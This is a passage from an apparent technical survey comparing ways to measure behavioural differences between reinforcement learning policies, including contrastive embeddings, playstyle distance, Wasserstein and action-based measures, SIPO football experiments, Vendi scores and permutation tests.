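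In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) create positive pairs by passing each trajectory through the encoder twice. The encoder randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, so it produces two slightly different vectors, or views, of the same trajectory. All views of other trajectories in the batch are negatives.

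Consider three of the courtyard patrols: Clockwise, Late (the same route started one step later) and Anticlockwise. They give six views. With the first view of Clockwise as the anchor and ρ = 0.1, the terms might be:

| Compared with the anchor | Similarity | Contribution to the sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise, second view | 0.9 | 8,103 | 57.6% |
| Late, two views | 0.8 | 2 × 2,981 | 42.4% |
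| Anticlockwise, two views | 0.1 | 2 × 2.7 | 0.04% |

The loss is −log 0.576, or 0.55. The gradient that pushes each negative away is proportional to its share, so training pushes Late away about 1,100 times as hard as Anticlockwise. If training lowers Late's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.001. Late and Anticlockwise are then equally far from Clockwise, although Late differs from it only in timing and Anticlockwise runs in the opposite direction. InfoNCE rewards an encoder for telling trajectories apart, whether or not the distances between them reflect how different they are.

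Suppose the designer treats Clockwise and Late as a positive pair, with the two views of Anticlockwise as negatives. At the original similarities, the loss is 0.002. This objective does not require the encoder to separate the two clockwise patrols, so the encoder can discard timing altogether. Pairing each patrol with a shuffled copy of its positions would remove direction as well, because Clockwise and Anticlockwise visit the same corners equally often. The choice of positives therefore affects which differences count, as the choice of alignment does in a ground cost, though it is harder to see in the finished distance.

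The study by Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert also treats segments of one trajectory as positives. This favours features that last through an episode, such as a gait, over a single event that leaves no trace in other segments. *CLASS* (2025) trains an encoder for robot manipulation by pulling together observations that precede similar action sequences, which reduces the influence of the scene's appearance. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (2026) reports a point-maze test in which situations that call for movement in the same direction formed tight, separate clusters only when the encoder used a contrastive loss on whole action sequences. Using only the next action, or predicting the actions by regression, worked less well.

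Training on two views of the same trajectory gives less control over what the encoder learns, because the views don't specify a difference for it to ignore. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls the result feature suppression. When several features would each distinguish the inputs, a network may use the easy ones and ignore the rest, for example using colour and ignoring shape in images. A low InfoNCE loss doesn't rule this out. Adjusting the training to improve how the encoder represented one feature often worsened how it represented another.

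### Classifying which policy produced a trajectory

If the policies have labels, one can train a classifier to predict which policy i produced a trajectory τ. The loss is −log q(i|τ), where q is the classifier's probability, and the embedding is the output of an inner layer. This loss encourages the encoder to keep anything that identifies a policy and to drop variation between episodes of the same policy.

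The classifier's accuracy can also serve as a distance. If the two policies are equally common in the data, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation between their trajectory distributions. The best possible average log loss is log 2 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence. Classification therefore has the same main weakness as both measures, because it ignores the size of a difference.

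Suppose two robots stand still, and one holds its head tilted one degree further than the other. If the sensor readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a classifier with its cut-off halfway between the two angles makes about one mistake in 3.5 million readings. Now suppose two delivery robots choose between two rooms ten metres apart. One goes left 60% of the time and the other goes right 60% of the time. The best classifier that sees one delivery identifies the robot correctly only 60% of the time, although the W1 distance between the robots' distributions of destinations is 2 metres.

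Longer episodes make trivial cues even more powerful. If two policies differ at each step by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise, the best possible accuracy in telling them apart rises from 52% with one step to 94% with 1,000, even though the difference at each step stays the same.

Some methods train varied skills by rewarding a policy when a classifier can identify its skill from the states it visits. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that even marginal differences in state can maximise this reward. The reward approximates the mutual information between skills and states, which doesn't change if every difference shrinks to a hundredth of its size. In the paper's tests, DIAYN, a well-known method of this kind, taught a four-legged robot to strike different poses on the spot instead of walking in different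 directions.

Their remedy limits how far apart the encoder φ can place two states:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Each skill has a direction z in the embedding space, and the policy earns (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z at each step. The embedding is constrained so that the policy can move far in it only by moving far in the state space. The dual form of W1 places the same constraint on its score function, and in both cases larger differences between states can count for more. Skills trained this way covered more of the state space than those of earlier methods in five simulated environments. The state distance still depends on the units of its features.

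A designer can also restrict which variables the classifier uses. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an earlier method, DUSDi, that rewards skills for being identifiable from target variables and penalises them for being identifiable from the others.

Large behavioural differences can also be useless. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* that a robot rewarded for identifiable behaviour may reach for different targets that are all wrong. They instead use an autoencoder that reconstructs states to look for patterns in successful human demonstrations. They then train a policy to imitate each pattern and fine-tune that policy with the task reward alone.

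### Predicting returns

An encoder can also learn from each policy's return, R. The simplest loss is the squared error (v(z) − R)², where v is a network that predicts R from the policy's vector z. Such an encoder can discard every difference that doesn't affect the return, so it can give Left, Right and Coin the same vector.

Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, combine returns with reconstruction. They wanted a space in which one could search for a policy with a given performance. Their encoder reads an unordered set of state-action pairs from one trajectory, and a decoder uses the resulting vector to choose actions in new states. This part of the loss keeps different behaviours apart. A second part, Rank-N-Contrast, arranges them by return:

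−log [ exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖) / Σ exp(−‖z_i − z_l‖) ],

where the sum runs over all trajectories l whose return differs from that of i by at least as much as j's does. If trajectory i has a return of 9 and two others have returns of 8 and 5, the loss falls when the vector for 8 is closer to i's than the vector for 5 is. Unlike InfoNCE, it grades differences as well as separating them. Li and colleagues apply it separately to each of several rewards, each in its own projection of the shared space.

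They trained agents for the simulated cheetah and other robots with different reward weightings, and collected trajectories from both partly and fully trained agents. They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear model to predict returns from its vectors. On policies absent from the training set, the mean squared error was 0.201 with the full method, which included returns in the loss, and 0.850 with reconstruction alone. Including returns therefore led the encoder to arrange the same behaviours very differently, even though the reconstruction task was the same.

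In the main experiment, an optimiser searched the cheetah's embedding space for a policy with a target forward return and energy use within a set limit. In one case it started from a fast, wasteful policy with a forward return of about 8,000 and aimed for 6,000. The table shows the results of 100 such searches. A search counts as a success if its solution was acceptable according to the networks' predicted returns. The other two columns come from running the decoded policies.

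| Training signal | Success | Error in forward return | Violation of energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and return ranking | 98% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| The same, without the penalty that smooths the space | 62% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
| Reconstruction and InfoNCE | 55% | 25.5% | 8.9% |
| Reconstruction alone | 11% | 40.8% | 44.1% |

This is good evidence that using returns to shape the space makes it easier to search for returns. It doesn't show that the full method measures behavioural difference better in general, because the test favours the arrangement that the ranking loss imposes. Two gaits with the same speed and energy use could end up close together in this space, even though someone counting gaits would want them far apart.

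A behaviour embedding can be built without using returns. *Lever* (2026) summarises each policy by the state features it is expected to accumulate from a fixed set of reference states, then trains a separate predictor of return on these summaries. *AutoQD* (2025) embeds policies using fixed features instead of a trained encoder, so that distances between embeddings approximate the MMD between occupancy measures.

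### Recovering identity from unlabelled episodes

Recorded data often mixes unlabelled behaviour from many policies. In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Kang and Narasimhan (2026) asked whether an encoder could recover which policy produced each episode, even when the policies met different situations. They assumed only that the policy stays the same within an episode.

A method could pass an easy version of this test by detecting where each policy tends to be, or which actions it uses most. Kang and Narasimhan instead wanted the vector to describe the rule that links states to actions. In their model, Behavioral INR, a shared network predicts an action from a state, and a 64-number vector for each episode adjusts the network's internal signals. For a new episode, they freeze the network and search for the vector that best explains the recorded actions. They use the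 policy labels only afterwards, to test whether a simple linear classifier can identify the policy from the vectors.

In the hardest tests, the policies stayed the same but the test episodes covered different states or actions from the training episodes. The table shows the linear classifier's accuracy for the hopping robot, averaged over two seeds, as the length and number of episodes increased. The other three methods compute the vector directly from the recorded history.

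| Method | Original data | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral INR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| History encoder with the same kind of decoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| History encoder with a diffusion decoder | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

All four methods got perfect scores on the original data. Kang and Narasimhan attribute this to a shortcut, since the public policies often occupy different regions of the state space. Predicting actions well doesn't guarantee a good embedding. At 20×, the variational autoencoder predicted actions more accurately than Behavioral INR (median squared error of 0.31 against 0.40) but was worse at identifying policies.

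The advantage depended on the direction of the shift. When the researchers trained on the unusual episodes and tested on the ordinary ones, Behavioral INR scored 0.74 at 20× and the variational autoencoder scored 0.72.

Results on human data were weaker. With telemetry from 21 Formula 1 drivers, Behavioral INR identified drivers in unfamiliar racing contexts with 19% accuracy, compared with 15% for the next best method and 4.8% for guessing. With the shift reversed, its accuracy was 5.3%, hardly better than guessing. On chess games it did worse than the variational autoencoder even without a shift, at 37% against 77%. Chess players repeat openings and favourite moves, so a method can identify them by these habits without learning the full rule behind them. Behavioral INR works best when a policy is a complicated function of a continuous state and there are no obvious cues.

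### Playstyle distance and similarity

Instead of summarising a policy in one vector, one can use a learned encoder only to decide which situations are comparable. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, build on a measure of this kind called playstyle distance:

1. Train an encoder that assigns each game screen to one of a finite set of discrete states.
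2. Find the discrete states that both players met.
3. In each shared state, compare the players' action distributions using the W2 distance.
4. Average the results over the first player's visits to the shared states, then over the second player's, and take the mean of the two.

We can apply this measure to the charger robot, using its three locations as the discrete states and total variation in place of W2. Left and its variant never enter the right room, so their distance is 0. Left and Shuttle act differently only in the left room, which takes up 99 steps of Left's 100-step log and 50 of Shuttle's, so their distance is 0.745. The measure avoids the error caused by borrowed reference states because its states come from the two policies being compared. But Left and Right share only the hall, where they disagree, so their comparison uses only that one state. The distance is undefined for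 policies that share no states.

Playstyle similarity, Lin and colleagues' extension, also counts the states that only one player met. Each shared state contributes e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two players' action distributions, divided by the average distance. The similarity is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of states that either player met. Suppose two players met ten states between them and shared four. If they acted identically in three of the shared states and had d = 1 in the fourth, their similarity would be (3 + 0.37)/10, or 0.34. The measure also combines several encoders, from one that maps every screen to the same state to one with an enormous number of states.

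The researchers tested these measures by matching a sample of play to the most similar sample among all the players. They used 25 rule-based drivers in one racing game, 24 human drivers in another and 20 trained agents in each of seven Atari games. Playstyle similarity identified the right player more than 90% of the time with 512 observation-action pairs, which is less than half an episode. The paper's summary gives the requirement as fewer than 512 pairs. The researchers trained the encoders without style labels.

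The table gives the accuracy of playstyle distance in some of the games, using 1,024 pairs.

| Game | One state for all screens | About a million states | Three encoders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, rule-based drivers | 35% | 67% | 78% |
| Racing, human drivers | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| Asterix | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pong | 50% | 92% | 92% |

When all screens are treated as one state, the measure compares only how often each player uses each action. That was enough to identify every Ms. Pac-Man agent, so perfect identification there is weak evidence that the agents had different strategies. In Asterix, action frequencies alone usually failed, and identifying agents also depended on the situations in which they acted.

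Lin and colleagues also tried averaging each player's screen embeddings on the same games. Averaging did little better than guessing for the rule-based drivers, whose views of the track were nearly the same. It worked much better for the human drivers, whose styles were visible on screen, for example as blue flames from the nitro boost.

Counting unshared states can also reduce accuracy. In the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random, so even two games by one player contain different boards. In a test on ten versions of one 2048 agent, saved at different points in training, playstyle distance identified the right version 98.9% of the time and playstyle similarity 71.3%. Among 200 human Go players, playstyle similarity identified the right player 97% of the time from the first ten moves of each game, when the query and reference sets each held 100 games per player. With one game per player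 in each set, its accuracy was 3%.

A measure can identify a player's style without identifying the player's aim. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) describes playstyle as a reflection of an agent's beliefs, values and intentions. But the measure almost perfectly distinguished ten versions of the 2048 agent that all came from the same training run, and the rule-based drivers differed only in target speed and action noise. High accuracy in these tests shows that players have recognisable habits, but not whether their aims differ.

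### Checking what an embedding has kept

One can test how the distance between learned embeddings behaves even if nobody can say what their coordinates mean, which is a common objection to them. A distance of 0.3 between two 64-number vectors has no obvious interpretation, unlike a feature such as walking speed.

A basic check is to test the embedding on policies that were absent from training. Li and colleagues' linear rule had an error of 0.029 on the training data and 0.201 on held-out policies, about seven times as large. Vectors for unfamiliar policies were therefore less reliable even for what the encoder was trained to capture. Their method also has a decoder, so a second check is to turn a vector back into a policy and run it. For the cheetah, the decoded policy's return was mostly within 10% of the original's.

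Another check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the camera angle, the starting position or the moment when recording begins, and see how far the vector moves. If it moves as far as the typical distance between two policies, a threshold based on that distance will count irrelevant changes as new behaviours. Kang and Narasimhan coloured their Formula 1 embeddings first by driver and then by track, and found that the track was easier to make out, so a comparison of drivers using those vectors could reflect differences between tracks instead.

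One can also test a measure by changing the behaviour by known amounts. Lin and colleagues compared a noise-free driver with a target speed of 60 against drivers with target speeds from 60 to 80. Playstyle similarity fell steadily from 0.075 to 0.047. The 0.075 came from comparing two samples from the same driver, so a similarity far below 1 can still mean that the behaviour is the same. Across speeds and noise levels, nine of the ten sequences they checked were in the right order with playstyle similarity, compared with three with single-encoder playstyle distance. When the reference driver was in the middle of both ranges, only three sequences were in the right order even with playstyle similarity.

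Finally, people can watch the policies. Mone and colleagues use their embedding to flag pairs with similar returns but distant vectors, and leave an analyst to decide whether the difference matters. In their illustrative example, a submarine can collect treasure on the left or right of a map, and policies with similar returns may head in opposite directions. An analyst can also watch each policy beside its nearest neighbours to look for visible differences that the encoder has discarded. Differences that don't show up on video, such as a slightly lower dose of insulin at every step, are much harder to spot.

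## How the same policies are judged by different measures

Which of two policies is closer to a third can depend on the measure used. A small grid shows this, and a reader can check every number by hand.

### Three routes across a grid

An agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from the top left square, (0,0), to the bottom right square, (4,4). The first number counts squares to the right and the second counts squares down. Each move goes one square right or down, so every route takes eight moves, and all routes earn the same reward. Route A is a staircase that starts by going right, B is a staircase that starts by going down, and C follows the top edge and then the right edge. Between the start and the finish, they pass through these squares:

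| After move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) |
| 2 | (1,1) | (1,1) | (2,0) |
| 3 | (2,1) | (1,2) | (3,0) |
| 4 | (2,2) | (2,2) | (4,0) |
| 5 | (3,2) | (2,3) | (4,1) |
| 6 | (3,3) | (3,3) | (4,2) |
| 7 | (4,3) | (3,4) | (4,3) |

A and B would look alike to most people because they are never more than one diagonal step apart, while C goes around the corner of the grid.

To compare actions, we assume that each policy would make the same move as the other on squares that only the other visits. Each route has eight decisions, so each pair has 16. A and B choose differently at all four squares they both visit, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Each of these squares counts once per route, so A and B disagree on 8 of the 16 decisions. A and C choose differently only at (1,0), where A goes down and C goes right, so they disagree on 2 of 16. The KL divergence is infinite for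 both pairs, because a single disagreement between deterministic policies is enough to make it infinite.

Of its seven intermediate squares, A shares three with B and two with C, so the total variation is 4/7 for A and B and 5/7 for A and C. The transport cost uses the straight-line distance between squares as its ground cost. The optimal plan from A to B moves four squares one diagonal step each, for a total of 4√2. The optimal plan from A to C moves four squares one diagonal step each and moves (2,2) two diagonal steps to (4,0), for a total of 6√2.

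The dual form confirms that no plan has a smaller total distance. Give each square (x,y) the score (x − y)/√2, so that the scores of two squares never differ by more than the distance between them. The scores on a route add up to 4/√2 for A, −4/√2 for B and 16/√2 for C. The totals for A and B differ by 8/√2 = 4√2, and those for A and C differ by 12/√2 = 6√2. These differences equal the total distances of the two plans.

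| Measure | A – B | A – C | Closer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action disagreement | 1/2 | 1/8 | C |
| KL between actions | ∞ | ∞ | Neither |
| Total variation between squares visited | 4/7 | 5/7 | B |
| Total transport cost | 5.7 | 8.5 | B |

The last row gives each square a weight of 1. Dividing by seven gives W1 distances of 0.81 and 1.21.

Action disagreement and transport cost rank the pairs in opposite order, and both rankings are defensible. Under the rule for unvisited squares, A and C differ only in their instruction at (1,0). If C went down there, it would follow route A exactly. Someone who wants to edit a policy or predict its next decision could reasonably call A and C close, but someone who cares where the agent goes would not.

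The rule for unvisited squares also affects the numbers. If both staircase policies always headed back to the diagonal, and C always went right until it reached the edge, A and C would disagree on 6 of 16 visits instead of 2. A and B would still disagree on 8.

Total variation agrees with transport cost here, but it would be 1 for any route that shares no intermediate squares with C, whether that route runs beside C or along the opposite edges of the grid.

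Policies can also be compared by simple summaries of their trajectories. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trajectories of language-model agents by their mix of actions, the locations they visit, their changes of direction and the area they cover. On the grid, A, B and C each make four moves right and four down and cover nine squares, so they are identical in mix of actions and area covered. Counting changes of direction would group A with B, since both turn seven times and C turns once.

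### Idle players and passing routes

In 2023, Fu and colleagues made the fullest direct comparison of these measures in trained agents. The rival methods dated from 2019 to 2022, and most populations had only four policies, so the paper's rankings may not hold for newer methods or larger populations. Its examples of how measures fail remain more useful than the rankings.

The paper starts with a grid of the same size but different routes, so its numbers differ from those above. Two routes run along the diagonal and a third follows the boundary.

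| Measure | Two diagonal routes | Diagonal and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Small | Large |
| KL between actions | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon between trajectories | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Action disagreement | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Euclidean distance between action vectors | 2.6 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance between position vectors | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Total transport cost | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Only the measures based on positions reproduce the human order. The action measures either tie or reverse it.

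Their second example comes from a football simulator. While teammates attack, one player stands idle at the back and presses arbitrary buttons. As with the two buttons that both move a robot left, these presses can create a large distance between the actions of two team policies even though the attack is the same. A training method that rewards differences in actions can therefore reward the idle player's button presses while the team's strategy stays the same.

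Fu and colleagues' method, SIPO, trains policies one at a time and rewards each for visiting states far from those visited by earlier policies. One version measures the distance with a Gaussian kernel and the other with a learned Wasserstein score. The table compares both versions with five other ways of training four policies. It gives the number of distinct strategies each method produced, judged by passing route and averaged over three seeds.

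| Method | What it compares | Three attackers, one defender | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPO, Wasserstein | States | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| SIPO, kernel | States | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| DIPG | States, by MMD | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| DvD | Actions | 3.0 | – | – |
| RSPO | Actions, by cross-entropy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| SMERL | Whether states identify the policy | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| New seeds only | Nothing | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

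DvD ran out of memory in the two scenarios with eleven players a side. Differences of a few tenths mean little, because the standard deviations across seeds were as high as 0.8. The gap widened with ten policies in the small drill, where the Wasserstein version found 5.7 strategies, the kernel version 4.3, DIPG 3.7 and RSPO 2.3.

The methods differ in how they train as well as in their measures, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the measure. DIPG, Masood and Doshi-Velez's diversity-inducing policy gradient, used the same kernel width and state features as SIPO's kernel version but found one fewer strategy in each of the larger scenarios. Much of that gap therefore probably comes from the training procedure. Two further experiments kept the procedure fixed and changed only the measure.

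| Measure within SIPO | Three attackers, one defender | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between states | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy between actions instead | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Kernel on states | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kernel on states and actions | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

These results are much better evidence against action measures. Replacing state distances with cross-entropy barely changed the number of strategies found in the small drill but reduced it by more than one in the corner scenario. Adding actions to the states reduced it even more there, from 2.7 to 1.0, so all four policies used the same passing route. The harm appeared in the scenarios with more players, where more of the actions have no effect on the attack.

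The kernel's width helps explain why adding actions made the results so much worse. The researchers coded each player's action as a list of zeros with a single 1, so one player pressing a different button adds 2 to the squared distance between two situations. They set the squared kernel width to 0.02. If the action codes enter the kernel unscaled, that one change reduces the similarity to e^(−50), which is practically zero. A different attack and a different button press by the idle player would then both get a similarity near zero.

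However, the training procedure mattered at least as much as the measure. When the researchers kept the Wasserstein distance but replaced SIPO's way of enforcing it with a filter on trajectories, the count fell to 1.0 in both larger scenarios.

The strategies also varied in quality. In the counter-attack, the Wasserstein version's four policies won 41% of their matches on average, and the last of them won only 17%. Training with new seeds gave a win rate of 50%. The researchers took each passing route from a winning episode, so a policy that seldom won could still add a strategy to the count.

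### Four strategies with less spread than one

In the same paper, Fu and colleagues initially scored the football policies by state entropy, which measures how widely a population's visits spread across states. They estimated it from the distance between each visited state and its twelfth-nearest neighbour. This state-based measure clearly failed, because its scores didn't match what they saw in the replays.

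In one comparison, four policies trained with new seeds all kept passing to the same player, while four SIPO policies used four different passing patterns. The repetitive policies had the higher entropy, 0.0397 against 0.0378. The averages for the counter-attack scenario show the same conflict:

| Method | State entropy | Distinct passing routes |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds only | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| SIPO, kernel | 0.037 | 3.3 |
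| DIPG | 0.036 | 2.3 |
| RSPO | 0.034 | 2.0 |
| SIPO, Wasserstein | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The method with the highest entropy has the fewest passing routes, and the one with the lowest entropy has the second most. Fu and colleagues explain that players in this scenario stand close together, so an extra pass hardly changes the state. Shooting from a different position changes it a lot, even when the passes before the shot are the same.

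Entropy measures the spread of pooled visits, while SIPO trains on distances between policies, so this result doesn't show that SIPO's own measure fails. But the same cause would affect any measure based on straight-line distances between positions, because a short pass to a different player can change the tactic and still have a low ground cost.

The researchers therefore wrote a rule for football. At each step of a winning episode, it finds the attacking player nearest to the ball, discarding the step if no player is close enough to the ball. It then removes consecutive repeats to get a route, so players 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 and 10 become 7–9–10. Two policies count as the same if their routes are identical. The rule ignores running speed and where the shot was taken. A policy that varies its passes from one episode to the next also has no single route.

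The researchers' judgement therefore decided the result twice, first when they rejected entropy because it disagreed with the replays, and then when they chose passing routes as what it should have detected. A coach studying finishing might have kept the variation in shooting positions and treated the extra passes as noise, and could then have found the policies trained with new seeds more varied.

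The choice is defensible, since anyone can check it against the replays and the rule applies equally to every method. But the researchers made it after seeing the first scores, and it moved their method ahead of simple retraining in the counter-attack. The experiment shows that SIPO's state distances led to more passing routes than action measures did, but it can't show that state distances are better for every purpose.

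For a simulated humanoid, Fu and colleagues instead measured the distance between joint torques, which are close to actions. On this measure, the action-based RSPO tied with SIPO's kernel version at 0.53, while SIPO's Wasserstein version scored 0.71 and DIPG scored 0.12. In two StarCraft battles, the researchers kept state entropy because different winning strategies tend to use different parts of the map. On the harder battle, the kernel version scored 0.072 and the Wasserstein version 0.056, the reverse of their order on the humanoid.

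They also note that state distances can mislead when a state contains many irrelevant features, because a method can make policies differ only in those features, which a viewer wouldn't notice. In one test, they added as many random numbers as there were real features, and the Wasserstein version still found 3.0 strategies in the small drill. This was a mild test, because random numbers have the same distribution under every policy and so don't help a learned score tell policies apart. An irrelevant feature that a policy can control, such as where an idle player stands, would be harder to filter out.

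### A different yardstick for each task

In robotics, the most useful distance measure can change from one task to the next. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) report in *Trajectory First* that existing methods that optimise diversity under a constraint often explore too little in complex tasks such as robotic manipulation, so the policies lack variety. They propose exploring whole trajectories before learning step-by-step policies. Judging whether the resulting policies are distinct still requires choosing what to compare. For example, if two policies push a cube along the same path but hold the arm in different poses, they count as distinct when compared by joint angles but the same when compared by the cube's path.

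*Dual-Force* (2025) compares policies by their successor features in both of its tasks, but uses different features for each. For walking, the features are the robot's 12 joint positions, out of 48 numbers in the state. For moving around obstacles, they are the body's linear and angular velocity, six numbers out of 171. A new gait therefore counts directly as a difference in the first task, but in the second it counts only if it changes the body's velocity.

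*Stability-Guided Exploration for Diverse Motion Generation* (2026) measures separately where a robot's motions end and how they get there. Coverage is the share of a fixed set of stable states that the motions reach. A second measure is the average Hausdorff distance between paths that end in the same stable state. The Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. For the grid routes, including start and finish, it is 1 between A and B and 2.2 between A and C. A method that reached many end states by one path each would have high coverage but no Hausdorff score. The study also reports the number of paths and the entropy of the states they visit.

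### Reporting several measures together

Rodriquez and Ghawaly (2026), in *Characterizing Behavioral Policy Differentiation under Aggregation and Credit Assignment*, also report several measures and choose not to combine them. They study teams of three spiking neural networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. Each team jointly controls one simulated system, and the researchers test which training rules make the three networks' policies differ.

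Under shared credit, every network receives the whole team's score. Under marginal credit, each receives the amount by which the team's score would fall without it. The study trained 50 teams under each combination of conditions in three control tasks and compared the members in three ways:

- Action disagreement is the share of 1,000 probe states in which two members choose different actions, averaged over the pairs.
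- DvD (diversity via determinants) turns each member's actions on the same probe states into a vector, builds a table of similarities between the vectors and takes its determinant.
- Occupancy MMD compares the state-action pairs that each member produces when it controls the system alone.

If two of a group's three members are identical and the third disagrees with them everywhere, action disagreement is 2/3, since two of the three pairs disagree completely. But DvD is 0, because two rows of the similarity table are identical. DvD penalises redundancy anywhere in the group, however different the remaining member is.

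The next table shows how much marginal credit increased each measure when the most confident member chose the team's action. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Task | DvD | Action disagreement | Occupancy MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.013 | 0.108* | 0.066 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 0.070 | 0.102* | 0.044 |
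| MountainCar (rocking a car up a hill) | 0.088* | 0.037 | 0.028 |

A study that reported only action disagreement would have found an effect in the first two tasks, and one that reported only DvD would have found one in the third. A study that reported only occupancy MMD would have found no clear effect in any of them. But all nine estimates are positive, so the measures differ more in the strength of the evidence they give than in its direction.

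Rodriquez and Ghawaly give less weight to occupancy MMD because the networks evolved to work as a team. A network running alone is outside its training conditions, so the measure partly reflects how it fails. They also warn that none of the three measures identifies a member's role. Two members can choose different actions in the same state even if the team would succeed without that difference.

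Measures tend to agree when the contrast is large. *Moving Out* (2025), a study of people and AI agents moving objects together, used an entropy measure and a kernel distance inspired by Fu and colleagues. Data from 36 people scored higher on every measure than data from four experts or from a trained agent.

Small differences in diversity are harder to detect. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) compared sets of mathematical solutions written by language models, and checked how often each diversity measure gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. Existing measures did well when one set used a single approach and the other used several, but had trouble when both sets were already varied and one contained an additional approach. Detecting an extra passing route in a population that already has two or three is a similar problem.

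### A proposed general standard

Task-specific yardsticks make it hard to compare results across studies. *Beyond Reward Maximization*, a workshop paper from March 2026, proposes the Temporal Vendi Score as a standard that doesn't depend on the domain. It builds on the Vendi Score, which *VendiRL* (2025) had already applied to reinforcement learning. To calculate a Vendi Score for n items, one puts their pairwise similarities in a matrix K, with 1 on the diagonal, and finds the eigenvalues λ of K/n. These add up to 1, and the score is

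VS = exp( −Σ λ log λ ).

The score ranges from 1, when all n items are identical, to n, when they have no similarity. It therefore works as an effective number of different items, and it doesn't need a cut-off.

The Temporal Vendi Score applies this formula to trajectories sampled from an agent. Its similarities account for the order of states and the environment's temporal structure, so it can distinguish trajectories that visit the same states in a different order. In simple environments where the researchers controlled the number of ways to solve the task, it ranked diversity more reliably than standard baselines. They also applied it to a high-dimensional continuous environment.

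The formula is general, but its result depends on the similarities. For two items with similarity k, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The table gives the ordinary Vendi Score for the grid routes under two similarity measures, the share of intermediate squares in common and the share of visits on which the policies agree.

| Similarity | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Squares in common | 1.82 | 1.92 |
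| Agreement between actions | 1.75 | 1.26 |

The order reverses again. *VendiRL* allows for this by letting the user choose the similarity function, on the grounds that evaluating diversity usually requires a hard commitment to one notion of it. Choosing a similarity function that depends on order and timing is also such a commitment, since it could rate two patrols as different when they differ only in when they set off.

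### What each family counts

The table below sets out what each family of measures treats as a difference, with examples from this and earlier sections.

| Family | Differences it counts | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Divergences and distances between actions | Any different choice in a reference state, including buttons with the same effect and the actions of idle players | Where a choice leads, and choices outside the reference states |
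| Total variation, KL and chi-squared between state visits | Time spent in different states, even neighbouring ones | How far apart the states are, the order of visits, and actions that lead to the same states |
| MMD between state visits | Time spent in dissimilar states, up to the range of the kernel | Further separation beyond that range, and the order of visits |
| Successor features | Different average values of the chosen features | Anything outside the features, and differences that average out |
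| Wasserstein distance between state visits | How far apart the visited states are, in the chosen units | The order of visits; gives little weight to events that barely change the state, such as a short pass |
| Wasserstein distance between trajectories | Whatever the ground cost includes, such as order, timing or route | Whatever the ground cost leaves out, such as timing under time-warped alignment |
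| Learned embeddings | Whatever the encoder kept to reduce its training loss | Whatever the loss let it discard, such as differences with no effect on return |
| Task-specific summaries | The chosen event or quantity, such as a passing route or a cube's path | Everything else, such as the pose of the arm that moved the cube |

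## From a distance to a verdict

Every family of measures gives a number, but counting distinct policies requires a yes or no for each pair. Although data alone can show whether two policies differ at all, someone has to choose the threshold above which the difference matters.

### Testing for any difference

Suppose one walking policy covers 10, 11, 12 and 13 metres in four episodes, and another covers 14, 15, 16 and 17. Their averages are 4 metres apart. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain this gap. If the policies behaved identically, it wouldn't matter which episode came from which policy, so we can divide the eight episodes into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculate the gap each time. Of the 70 divisions, only the original and the one with the two groups swapped give a gap of 4, so chance would produce such a gap with probability 2/70, or about 0.03.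 Most researchers would conclude that the policies differ.

*AdaStop* (2023) compares the scores of reinforcement learning agents with permutation tests, which keep the rate of false alarms at a chosen level however small the sample is. The same tests can compare behaviour if a distance between two sets of trajectories replaces the gap between average scores. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) similarly compares the MMD between two agents' trajectories with the values obtained by resampling from the pooled trajectories. A permutation test on trajectories should shuffle whole episodes rather than single states, because successive states in an episode depend on each other.

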